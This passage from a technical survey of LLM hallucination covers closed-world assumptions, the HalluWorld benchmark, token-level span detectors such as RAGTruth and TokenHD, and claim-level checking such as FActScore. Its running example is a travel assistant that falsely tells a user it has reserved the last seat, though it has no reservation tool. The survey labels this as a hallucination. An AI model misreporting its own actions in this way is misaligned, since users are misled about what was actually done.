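| Author of the summary | Follows from the article (%) | Neither (%) | Contradicts the article (%) |
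|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with pretraining | 41.8 | 37.8 | 20.4 |
| Journalists | 32.8 | 47.2 | 20.0 |

The transformer's hallucination rate is 58.2 per cent if the last two columns both count as hallucinations, and 20.4 per cent if only contradictions count. These figures are rough because the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.43) with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness.

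### Does an extra rule repair this?

The rules in *W* offer a possible repair. Liu and colleagues' news summary example includes the rule that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events". If the article is complete, anything missing from it did not happen, and the unknown claims become false. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. It lets an agent conclude that a simple statement is false if the agent cannot derive that it is true, according to *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of the online textbook at artint.info.

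One of the verdicts in the example seems to depend on this rule. The article reports that TechCorp missed analysts' expectations and that its chief executive blamed supply chain disruptions. The summary claims that she praised the company's strong performance. Liu and colleagues mark this claim as false because it contradicts her explanation of the shortfall, but she could have said both things, so the claim is clearly false only if the article reports everything she said.

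The rule brings the template closer to the summarisation tradition, but it has three problems. First, it makes true additions false. If the tool result is treated as complete and doesn't mention when Terminal 5 opened, the true claim that it opened in 2008 counts as false. Maynez and colleagues would also call the date a hallucination, but they could classify it as factual. Under the rule, "false" means only "absent from the source", so a hallucination is no longer evidence that the model has an inaccurate picture of the world.

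The rule also mishandles negative statements. Suppose an article about a factory fire does not mention injuries, and a summary adds that nobody was hurt. Since the article doesn't imply that anyone was hurt, the rule makes "somebody was hurt" false and the summary's addition true. But an annotator looking for unsupported content would mark that addition, and it could badly mislead a reader.

Finally, the rule can contradict the source. If an article reports that either the chairman or the finance director will resign, it implies neither that the chairman will resign nor that the finance director will. The rule therefore makes both statements false, although the article says that one of them is true.

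A better repair is to change the claim rather than the reference world. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement attributable to a source if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that the statement holds "according to" the source. The remark about Terminal 5 becomes "According to the tool result, Terminal 5 opened in 2008", which is false regardless of when the terminal opened. "According to the article, nobody was hurt" is also false. Unsupported statements then count as hallucinations under Liu and colleagues' formula, without assuming that the article is complete.

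This works if the output is supposed to report the source, as a summary is. It is less clear that it works for the travel assistant, because the user might reasonably take the opening date as general knowledge. Researchers therefore have to decide, for each kind of output, whether a claim's absence from the source counts against it. They can record that decision in the template.

### Extracting claims, hedges and open worlds

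The formula applies to atomic claims, so someone must first extract those claims from the model's sentences. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a system outputs "he was 25 years old", which a judge can check only after expanding it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". In another, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the system claims that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The judge must add the times and know that these three films make up the trilogy. Two judges who extract or interpret claims differently can reach different verdicts with the same *W* and *P*.

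Liu and colleagues offer a practical response to this problem. Software can directly check the answers to factual and multiple-choice questions, and for longer text they suggest using a lightweight model to split the output into claims. That model can also make mistakes. Xu (2025) makes a similar point about detectors in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, arguing that they too have to generalise beyond their training data, so they move the problem from one model to another.

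Hedged statements are also hard to judge. If the assistant writes "The flight probably leaves at 08:55", it could be claiming that the flight leaves at 08:55, which is false, or that this time is likely, which the truth function has no obvious way to assess. A judge who ignores "probably" penalises the assistant for its caution, but if the judge always accepts the hedge, the assistant can avoid being marked as hallucinating by hedging every claim. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain, and they treat training in calibration and abstention as work on the model's confidence rather than on its picture of the world. This works well for "I don't know", which makes no false claim about the flight, but it doesn't settle how to judge "probably".

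The template at least avoids the problems of a stricter definition. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) represent the truth as a computable function and define hallucination as any inconsistency between the model and that function. They prove that language models cannot learn all computable functions, and conclude that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate. A different Xu objects that many different sentences can express a correct answer, and that "I don't know" differs from the expected answer but isn't simply wrong. Neither objection applies to a definition based on false claims.

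Another of Xu's arguments does apply. He holds that an intelligent system has to work with unbounded space, time and tasks, so no finite record covers everything it may meet. For a question about a medical treatment or a company's prospects, nobody can write down a complete *W*. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their examples by using narrow questions that official records settle, such as who won a prize. For benchmarks, they propose artificial worlds whose state is fully known, which is sensible for experiments but does not extend the definition to questions with no authoritative answer.

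The facts in *W* can also change. Xu gives the example of a system that learned that the capital of China was Chang'an, although the capital is now Beijing. He calls this outdated knowledge rather than hallucination, and Bang and colleagues would too. Under the template, it is a hallucination if *W* describes the present, but not if *W* describes the world when the system learned the fact. Liu and colleagues leave benchmarks with a changing *W* to future work.

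### HalluWorld

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2026) applies the definition to three kinds of artificial or recorded world. The gridworlds are small game maps with rooms, doors, keys and hazards such as fire and rising water. They have 33 levels and 839 questions. The chess section has 350 questions about positions reached by playing 14 random legal moves from real puzzles, so that models cannot rely on familiar games. The terminal section has 529 questions about recordings of an agent attempting 110 software tasks by typing commands on a Linux computer.

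In the gridworlds and chess, software computes the correct answers from the state of the game, so no annotator has to judge them. The terminal answers are less independent of a model's judgment, because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from the recorded commands, outputs and file changes, and rated how answerable and difficult they were. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with the top rating for answerability and one of the top two for difficulty.

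There are five types of question. Perceptual questions ask about something directly visible, such as the number of blue balls on a map. Memory questions require the model to track earlier observations. Causal questions ask it to predict or explain effects, such as which tiles will be passable after the water rises. Uncertainty questions test whether it recognises that the evidence is insufficient. Compound questions combine several of these skills.

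The researchers tested 15 models or model settings in the gridworlds, 18 in chess and 13 in the terminal, all from May 2026 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for two of them, with extended reasoning switched on.

| Model and world | Overall | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, gridworlds | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
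| GPT-5.5, chess | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, gridworlds | 6.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chess | 24.7 | 22.7 | 2.1 | 48.0 | Not tested | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 15.7 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 39.4 | 9.4 |

In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 hardly ever misreported what it could see on the map, but it got causal questions wrong a quarter of the time. The overall error rate of 5.0 per cent does not show this difference. In the terminal, it got only 0.9 per cent of causal questions wrong but missed 23.1 per cent of uncertainty questions, which it had almost never missed in the gridworlds. Performance on a type of question therefore does not necessarily carry over from one environment to another, so testing a model in a game may not show where it will fail at work.

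More reasoning did not always help. In the gridworlds, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on causal questions from 19.7 to 24.0 per cent and made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. In the terminal, Sonnet's overall accuracy rose from 79.2 per cent with no reasoning to 86.2 per cent with the most reasoning. Comparisons between reasoning and standard models are less reliable, because the reasoning models could use about 16,000 tokens and the standard models only 256.

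The experiments also show why it helps to specify the view and the policy. GPT-4o was wrong 6.8 per cent of the time when it received the gridworld as a list of objects and 13.6 per cent when it received a map drawn in text characters, although the two sets of levels were not identical. Some levels include notice boards or signposts that contradict what the model has observed, and the policy is that observations take precedence. Even strong models partly followed a false signpost. Accurate text could also be a problem, as on one level where Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0 per cent of the time with a correct notice board and 28.4 per cent without it.

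### What the questions leave out

HalluWorld shows that the definition can produce exact labels when the world is fully known. But HalluWorld treats every wrong answer as a hallucination, which is broader than the earlier paper intended. When GPT-4o counted 15 blue balls on a map with 14, it may have had a false picture of the map or miscounted. We cannot tell from the questions which happened, or whether a model that gave a definite answer was mistaken or bluffing.

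The uncertainty questions do not quite fit the formula either. On one gridworld level, the model never sees inside four sealed rooms and should say it can't determine what they contain. If it guesses that a room contains a red ball, and the room does, the claim is true in *W* and so is not a hallucination under the formula. A benchmark whose correct answer is "can't determine" would still mark the guess as wrong. That mark would be based on what the model could see, as in Rashkin and colleagues' test, rather than on the state of the world.

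Liu and colleagues interpret the uncertainty errors in the terminal as failures to abstain, but both uncertainty questions they print have the definite answer "contradicted". In one recording, the agent's script loaded the training data only to count the examples, then saved the model without training it. The question is whether the saved model contains updates learned from that data, and the recording shows that it does not. A model that answers yes has mistaken the existence of a file for evidence of training, which is an important error but not a failure to say "I don't know". The 23.1 per cent may therefore combine failures to abstain with misreadings of the evidence.

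All the answers have a fixed format, so HalluWorld does not test how claims are extracted from free text or how hedges are treated. It also tests only claims made in answer to a question. The travel assistant volunteered its statement about the reservation, and a model that answers "Did you reserve the seat?" correctly might still volunteer the same falsehood.

The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers present the world. In another gridworld experiment, the models answered questions in the middle of a conversation about moving through the map. GPT-5.5 was wrong 27.4 per cent of the time, and 40.7 per cent when it saw the same states without the navigation. Both rates are far above the 5.0 per cent in the main test, so even with a fully specified *W*, a hallucination rate describes a model only for the questions and conditions tested.

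## Token-level accounts: marking the words that are wrong

HalluWorld marks each whole answer as right or wrong, which works because its answers have a fixed format. The travel assistant's reply mixes right and wrong details, and a traveller would want to know which words to distrust. A token-level account gives every token its own label.

### The definition

Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, took Maynez and colleagues' definition for summaries and applied it to translations as well. Let *S* be the source and *G* the output, a sequence of tokens *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on. A span of *G*, which can be as short as one token, is hallucinated if *S* does not support it. Paraphrases and valid inferences still count as supported. Each token then gets a label:

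*y*ᵢ = 1 if *g*ᵢ lies in a hallucinated span, and 0 otherwise.

In one of their examples, a translation replaces "Mike" with "Jerry" and adds "happily", which corresponds to nothing in the source. Both words get a 1. If a translation leaves something out, there is no token to label.

Taken literally, this definition labels too many tokens. If the tool result does not support "08:55", it also does not support "leaves at 08:55" or the whole answer, so every token would get a 1. Annotators need a rule for choosing among the unsupported spans. Zhou and colleagues told their annotators to mark the fewest words whose deletion or replacement would make the translation faithful.

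### Making training data from damaged sentences

Labels of this kind were scarce in 2020, so Zhou and colleagues manufactured them:

1. They took a correct sentence, such as a human translation, and removed or replaced some of its words at random.
2. They gave the damaged sentence to BART, a language model that restores damaged text. BART did not see the source, so it filled the gaps with plausible inventions.
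3. Software compared the refilled sentence with the original by edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Words that had to be deleted or substituted got a 1, and the rest got a 0.
4. They trained a second language model to predict these labels.

The labels are imperfect. If the original has "noon" and BART writes "midday", "midday" gets a 1 even though the meaning is the same. Zhou and colleagues accept such errors because the detector still learned something useful.

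They tested it on English translations of 250 Chinese sentences, from patents and texts about COVID-19, and on the summaries that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked. The last column of the table gives the F1 of a detector that flags every token. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of hallucinated tokens, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

| System that wrote the text | Hallucinated tokens (%) | Detector's F1 (%) | F1 from flagging everything (%) |
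|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, transformer without pretraining | 18.1 | 65.8 | 30.7 |
| Translation, transformer with pretraining | 11.1 | 41.9 | 20.0 |
| Summaries, recurrent network | 46.1 | 63.7 | 63.1 |
| Summaries, convolutional network | 52.9 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Summaries, transformer without pretraining | 46.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| Summaries, transformer with pretraining | 37.5 | 55.5 | 54.6 |

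The detector's average F1 was about 0.6, which was a good result for translations but no better than flagging every word for summaries. It still had some skill on summaries, since 57 per cent of the words it flagged in the recurrent network's summaries were hallucinated, compared with 46 per cent of all words. But when hallucinated tokens are this common, F1 barely separates a detector with modest skill from one with none. The detector did poorly on summaries partly because its underlying model could read only 512 tokens, so it often missed the end of the article.

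### The smallest span that repairs the text

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues developed the annotation rule further. Their annotators marked "minimal hallucinatory spans", the smallest pieces of text that would have to change for the response to be grounded in its source. The responses were news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions, most of them written by a Llama 2 model.

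According to one source, three consecutive strikes in bowling are called a turkey. If the reply gives the number as four, annotators mark only "four". In another example, an article reports that a speed skier has broken the world record twice, and the summary has "more than twice". Annotators mark "more than", because deleting those two words corrects the summary.

The label of a word can depend on the rest of the response. For example, if a reply says that getting a turkey is "pretty hard" and also includes information from the source, annotators treat the remark as chat and leave it unmarked, but they mark every word of the remark if it is the whole reply.

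Three annotators worked on each response. A token counts as hallucinated if at least two of them included it in a span. Suppose three annotators repair the travel assistant's claim "and I have reserved it for you" in different ways:

| Repair | and | I | have | reserved | it | for | you |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change "have" to "haven't" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change "have reserved" to "cannot reserve" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
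| Delete the clause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here is the whole answer, labelled by comparison with the tool result. Vertical strokes in the first column mark a plausible division into 30 tokens, though tokenisers differ.

| Tokens | Label for each | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| XY \| 117 \| leaves \| at \| 08 \| : | 0 | The tool result supports them |
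| 55 | 1 | Changing it to "25" repairs the time |
| from \| Heathrow \| Terminal \| 5 \| , | 0 | The tool result supports them |
| which \| opened \| in \| 2008 | 1 | The tool result has no date, so the clause has to go |
| . | 0 | Nothing to repair |
| One | 1 | Changing it to "No" repairs the count |
| seat \| is \| left \| , \| and \| I | 0 | They can stay |
| have \| reserved | 1 | Two of the three annotators marked them |
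| it \| for \| you \| . | 0 | They can stay |

Eight of the 30 tokens are hallucinated. If the reference were world facts, annotators would label the four tokens about 2008 as 0, leaving only four hallucinated tokens. The percentage of hallucinated tokens also depends on which repairs the annotators choose.

### RAGTruth

Many later detectors are trained or tested on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 model responses in which hired annotators marked the hallucinated spans. The responses came from six models from 2023, each given the same 2,965 inputs. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews, and summarised news articles.

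| Task | Responses | Responses with a hallucination (%) | Marked spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 5,934 | 29.1 | 2,927 |
| Describing businesses | 6,198 | 68.6 | 9,290 |
| Summarising news | 5,658 | 29.8 | 2,072 |

Two annotators labelled each response, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. The annotators sorted the spans into conflicts with the source and "baseless" additions, each either evident or subtle. Baseless additions were much more common. True statements that the source does not mention count as hallucinations, but they have an extra tag so that researchers who judge responses against a different reference can remove them. Another tag marks hallucinations about empty fields in the business data. For example, if the data do not record whether a bar has Wi-Fi and the model writes that it has none, the annotators mark a hallucination.

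RAGTruth's annotators often marked more text than the smallest correction would change. In one example, the source text gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for a 3D ultrasound, and 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for pictures. A model's response gave 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The annotators marked the whole phrase from "between" to "pictures", although changing two numbers would have corrected it. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) reports a median span length of six to eight tokens, depending on the model.

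Detectors trained on these labels find the spans much better than a prompted general model. Span scores are based on character overlap, so long words matter more than short ones. To avoid this, *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) converts the labels to tokens first.

| Detector | F1 for spans (%) | F1 for whole responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo with a prompt | 28.3 | 63.4 |
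| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 52.7 | 78.7 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 58.9 | 79.2 |

GPT-4-turbo's precision on spans was only 18.4 per cent, so most of the text it flagged was not hallucinated. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is about thirty times smaller than the Llama detector and can check 30 to 60 responses a second. Its lead on spans is a little uncertain, because Niu and colleagues did not publish their scoring code and Kovács and Recski had to write their own.

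A more recent detector looks at how a model's internal representation of each token changes when the documents are present. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, run an open model over the same answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without, and compute

Δ*h*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ(with documents) − *h*ᵢ(without documents),

where *h*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token *i* in the model's last layer. A classifier then learns which changes go with hallucinated tokens. Some supported tokens barely change, because the answer has already stated the fact they depend on. A second measure therefore takes account of changes in the earlier tokens that each token draws on.

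On RAGTruth's questions, the best version reached an average precision (precision summarised over all possible thresholds) of 0.59, while the weakest method tested scored about 0.05. Smoothing, which makes neighbouring tokens likely to share a label, raised the score from 0.53 to 0.59. It helps because annotators mark runs of words, so this improvement partly reflects how they annotate.

A detector that scores well on RAGTruth can score much lower on other datasets. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares detectors by AUROC, the probability that a hallucinated response gets a higher score than one without hallucinations. Guessing gives 50 per cent. LettuceDetect scored 91.9 per cent on RAGTruth's questions, but between 60.9 and 77.0 per cent on three other datasets.

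The original models are also old. *LEMON* (2026) adds responses from newer models and uses a language model instead of people to mark the spans. This annotating model rarely missed a clear hallucination, but it marked too many spans, especially in descriptions of businesses and answers to questions.

### TokenHD and errors in reasoning

TokenHD, the system in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (May 2026), extends token labels from documents to mathematics. Its rubric counts four things as hallucinated: a wrong calculation, an invalid inference, a claim that neither the problem nor standard mathematics supports, and a wrong intermediate conclusion that carries an error forward. Many people would call these mistakes, though Huang and colleagues had already classed a wrong last step in algebra as a faithfulness hallucination. TokenHD judges tokens by mathematical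 correctness, so its scores are not comparable with scores on RAGTruth.

Four "critic" models produced the training labels: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each of a large set of problems, and each critic copied out the fragments it considered wrong. Only 64 per cent of the fragments matched the solution word for word, because critics often changed the formatting or wording. o4-mini then tried up to three times to recover the original text, which raised the share to 98 per cent.

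Software turned the fragments into token labels. For one reading by critic *k*,

*a*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = 1 if token *i* overlaps a fragment that the critic marked, and 0 otherwise.

If a critic marks "08:55", all three tokens get a 1, even if only the minutes are wrong. Each critic reads a solution several times, and the average of its labels for token *i* is *ā*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. The combined score is a weighted average over the critics:

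*a*ᵢ = Σₖ *w*ₖ *ā*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾, with Σₖ *w*ₖ = 1.

The developers chose the weights on a small validation set, where stronger models had supplied a "ground truth" score *s*ᵢ for each token. The weights minimise the average over all solutions of

(1/*T*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − Σₖ *w*ₖ *ā*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)²,

where *T* is the number of tokens in the solution. o4-mini received a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 about 0.30 and QwQ-32B about 0.09. A token that o4-mini always marks, GPT-4.1 marks half the time and the others never mark would score 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. With equal weights, the four critics' combined labels had an F1 of 60.2 per cent against the ground truth. The learned weights raised it to 78.2.

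The developers then trained small detectors, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on about 49,000 solutions. Most tokens are correct, so a detector could do well in training by flagging almost nothing. To prevent this, the loss for each token, which training tries to reduce, gives more importance to the rare hallucinated ones:

ℓᵢ = −[*p* · *a*ᵢ log *ŝ*ᵢ + *n* · (1 − *a*ᵢ) log(1 − *ŝ*ᵢ)]

Here *ŝ*ᵢ is the detector's score, *n* is the share of tokens whose combined score is above a threshold, and *p* is the share at or below it. If 5 per cent of the tokens are above the threshold, *p* is 0.95 and *n* is 0.05, so missing a hallucinated token is penalised 19 times as heavily as an equally confident false alarm.

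GPT-5 and o3 marked the errors in the test solutions, and the average of their labels served as the ground truth. The table gives F1 for solutions with errors from two sets of problems, and the share of tokens left unflagged in correct solutions from the first set.

| Model | F1, Math-500 (%) | F1, AIME 2025 (%) | Unflagged in correct solutions, Math-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.5 | 48.9 | 99.8 |
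| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 68.9 | 98.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 56.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.6 | 56.2 | 98.6 |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 76.1 | 99.9 |
| o3 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 99.7 |

TokenHD-0.6B, the smallest detector, located errors better than QwQ-32B, a model about fifty times its size that had helped to label its training data. But false alarms are a bigger problem than the last column suggests. In a correct solution of 500 tokens, TokenHD-8B would flag about six tokens on average, and TokenHD-0.6B about 26.

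The rows for o3 and GPT-5 show that the ground truth is uncertain. Each model is compared with an average that includes its own labels, yet on Math-500 o3 falls 18 points short of full agreement and GPT-5 falls 13 points short. Human raters gave the labels 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science, which is reassuring, but they were judging existing labels with help from another language model. Finding the errors from scratch would be a harder test. The developers used different models to label the training and test data so that the detector could not simply imitate the models used to evaluate it. The fitted weights weaken that separation slightly, but they are only a handful of numbers.

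TokenHD also beat process reward models, which score each step of a solution. On Math-500 it scored 64.6 per cent, against 34.6 per cent for the larger of the two process reward models tested. Every token received the score of its step, so a model that correctly flagged a step with one wrong number was penalised for also flagging the step's correct tokens. The result confirms that step scores are too coarse to locate wrong tokens, but it does not show that process reward models miss more errors.

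The detector did much worse on solutions unlike those in its training data. Its F1 on Math-500 fell to 41.4 per cent when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions, and adding that model's solutions to the training data barely helped. On a set of programming problems, it scored 49.4 per cent, rising to 73.6 per cent when the training data included code.

### What token labels are good for

The most obvious use is to highlight doubtful words for a reader. Token labels can also work while the model is still writing. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state *h*ᵢ at each token. The simplest computes

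P(*y*ᵢ = 1) = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*),

where *w* and *b* are learned and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe needs only the text up to that token, so software could stop the model, go back and try again. On two of the three tasks, the best probes matched or beat an expert annotator at locating spans, but they worked poorly on tasks they had not been trained for. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, built a system that checks tokens during generation and rewrites suspect passages before the error spreads. Live checks may work best at the start of a hallucinated span, where Snel and Oh found the signal to be strongest. LettuceDetect and CORTEX, by contrast, check finished answers.

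Correction is a more demanding use. TokenHD's developers gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to Math-500 problems and up to three attempts to fix each one:

| Hint | Corrected at the first attempt (%) | Corrected within three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Your answer is wrong" | 8.5 | 16.9 |
| Suspect paragraphs marked | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Suspect tokens marked by TokenHD | 11.4 | 19.9 |
| Ground-truth errors marked | 14.4 | 20.3 |

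Token hints worked better than paragraph hints, mainly at the first attempt. Even with perfect hints, almost 80 per cent of the solutions were still wrong, so finding the error was a small part of the difficulty for this model.

A detector can also help choose between responses. Niu and colleagues took pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A response chosen at random contained a hallucination 52.4 per cent of the time. Choosing the response with fewer detected spans cut this rate to 41.1 per cent. Accepting only responses with no detected spans cut it to 19.3 per cent, but left 122 of the 450 inputs without an answer.

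TokenHD tried something similar with ten new solutions to each problem that GPT-4o-mini had first got wrong. Choosing the most common answer was right 25.8 per cent of the time, and choosing the solution with the lowest average score was right 31.8 per cent. The best rule, at 35.2 per cent, compared only the least suspicious token in each solution. This is strange for a detector meant to locate errors, because the least suspicious token should be the least likely to be wrong. The scores seem to carry information about the whole solution as well as about particular words.

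Token labels let developers train a model on the correct part of a flawed example. One translation system translated a Chinese sentence about a resistor as "the wire corresponds with the first capital". Only the last word is badly wrong, so discarding the whole sentence would waste the rest. Zhou and colleagues trained a translation system on machine-made examples like this one, ignoring the tokens that a detector had flagged. The system's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 19.3 to 20.3. Discarding whole examples raised it only to 19.9. The share of hallucinated tokens also fell, from 10.0 to 6.4 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because they used the same detector to flag the tokens and to measure the improvement.

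### Are particular words wrong?

All these uses assume that when a text is wrong, the error lies in particular words. This is usually true of names, numbers and dates. For example, replacing "Jerry" with "Mike" repairs the sentence. Nouns were the most common hallucinated words in Zhou and colleagues' translations and summaries.

A missing negation is harder to mark. If the source has "this is not a book" and the output has "this is a book", every word of the output is also in the source. The error is the missing "not", but labels can only go on words in the output. Zhou and colleagues mark "this is" as wrong.

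Words that are correct individually can also be combined wrongly. One of their examples has a source in which John likes Mary but Mary does not like John, and an output ending "and Mary likes John". Under the guidelines, annotators mark "and" and "likes", though neither word is false by itself. Similarly, in RAGTruth's ultrasound example, "20 and 32 weeks" and "the best pictures" both come from the source, and only their combination is wrong.

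An invalid inference may contain no false statement. An example is "Every flight from Terminal 5 is full. XY117 is full. So XY117 leaves from Terminal 5." All three statements could be true, and the error is in the word "So". An annotator could mark only that word, but a reader would struggle to see why it was highlighted. TokenHD's rubric therefore calls for marking the smallest clause or equation that makes the error meaningful, which is often closer to a claim than to a token.

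Errors that carry over into later steps are also difficult to mark. Suppose a solution gives 7 × 8 as 54, then adds 6 and gets 60. The addition is valid but its result is wrong. One of the rubric's rules is to mark both an error and any later error it causes. Another is to mark a later step only if it adds an independent mistake. "60" would get a 1 under the first rule and a 0 under the second.

These cases are not rare. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a revision of RAGTruth that changed the labels of 1,546 responses, 676 of which originally had no marked span. Of the 3,540 added spans, 39 per cent were unsupported generalisations, 25 per cent were numerical or logical inconsistencies and 18 per cent were inferences stated as fact. The revisers could mark a span in each case, so such errors have a rough location, but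 the original annotators missed them.

A defender of token labels can reply that, under the smallest-span rule, a 1 means that changing the word would repair the text, even if the word itself isn't false. Some small repair nearly always exists, even for a missing "not", and this reading suits an editor or a correction program well. But several repairs may be equally small. "This is a book" becomes faithful if "is" changes to "isn't", or if "a" changes to "no". Two careful annotators could therefore agree completely about what is wrong and each mark a different word.

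## Context-level accounts: judging claims and whole responses

Under a context-level account, a judge works out what the response claims and checks it against everything the model received. Annotators have to agree only on what is wrong, not on which word to mark.

### Splitting, comparing and combining

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the response into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing pronouns with names.
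3. Decide whether the context entails the claim, contradicts it or is silent.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score or a label for the whole response.

The third step depends on textual entailment. A text entails a claim if someone who read and believed the text would conclude that the claim is very probably true. This is looser than logical proof, because the reader may use ordinary background knowledge. For example, "Seats left: 0" entails "The flight is full", although a strict proof would need an extra premise defining "full". The text contradicts a claim if the same reader would conclude that the claim is very probably false. Researchers usually call the remaining cases "neutral". A claim does not count as entailed if the reader would accept it just as readily without the text, so a judge who knows when Terminal 5 opened cannot use that knowledge to count the date as supported by the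 tool result.

In the travel assistant's answer, the second step replaces "which" with the terminal, "it" with the last seat, and "I" and "you" with the assistant and the user.

| Claim after rewriting | Evidence in the context | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| XY117 leaves at 08:55 | The tool result gives 08:25 | Contradicted |
| XY117 leaves from Heathrow Terminal 5 | The tool result gives the same terminal | Entailed |
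| Heathrow Terminal 5 opened in 2008 | None | Silent |
| One seat is left on XY117 | The tool result gives 0 | Contradicted |
| The assistant has reserved the last seat on XY117 for the user | The assistant has no reservation tool and has called only the lookup tool | Contradicted |

If the context entails *e* of the *n* claims, one way to combine the verdicts is to report the share *e*/*n*, which is 20 per cent here. A stricter rule passes a response only if *e* = *n*. A more lenient one fails a response only if the context contradicts at least one claim. This answer does badly under all three, but the rules give different results for a better answer, such as "XY117 leaves at 08:25 from Heathrow Terminal 5, which opened in 2008". It scores 67 per cent under the first rule, fails under the second and passes under the third.

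### Classifiers and judge models

People can do every step, but the work is slow, and annotating each short biography for *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) cost about $4. Most benchmarks therefore use software for some or all of the steps.

An entailment classifier is a fairly small network trained on pairs of texts labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Vectara, which sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, uses a related model called HHEM that skips the first two steps. It takes an article and a complete summary and returns a single score between 0 and 1 for the whole summary. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

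A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the context, the response and written instructions, and replies with a label. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents FaithJudge, a system that first shows the judge a few other responses to the same source, annotated by people. People must annotate responses for every source, so the method suits a fixed benchmark better than live checking.

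### Checking claims against outside knowledge

The same procedure works for a response written without a document, if the judge supplies a reference. FActScore, a measure introduced by Min and colleagues, uses Wikipedia as the reference. It judges claims, as context-level accounts often do, but checks them against text the model may never have received.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. For a response *y* with a set of claims *A*(*y*),

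*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *A*(*y*) that Wikipedia supports) / |*A*(*y*)|,

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts that it answers. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that Wikipedia does not contradict itself.

Sentences would have been too large a unit, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. With smaller units, annotators also don't need a "partly supported" label, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes as subjective.

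| System | Prompts answered (%) | Claims per response | FActScore (%) | Approximate score without irrelevant claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 49 |
| ChatGPT | 85.8 | 34.7 | 58.3 | 65 |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 85 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages for each label. FActScore includes irrelevant claims in its denominator, so they lower the score as much as false ones do. The effect is largest for PerplexityAI, which searched the web and often copied results that had little to do with the person. Excluding irrelevant claims would raise its score by about 14 points.

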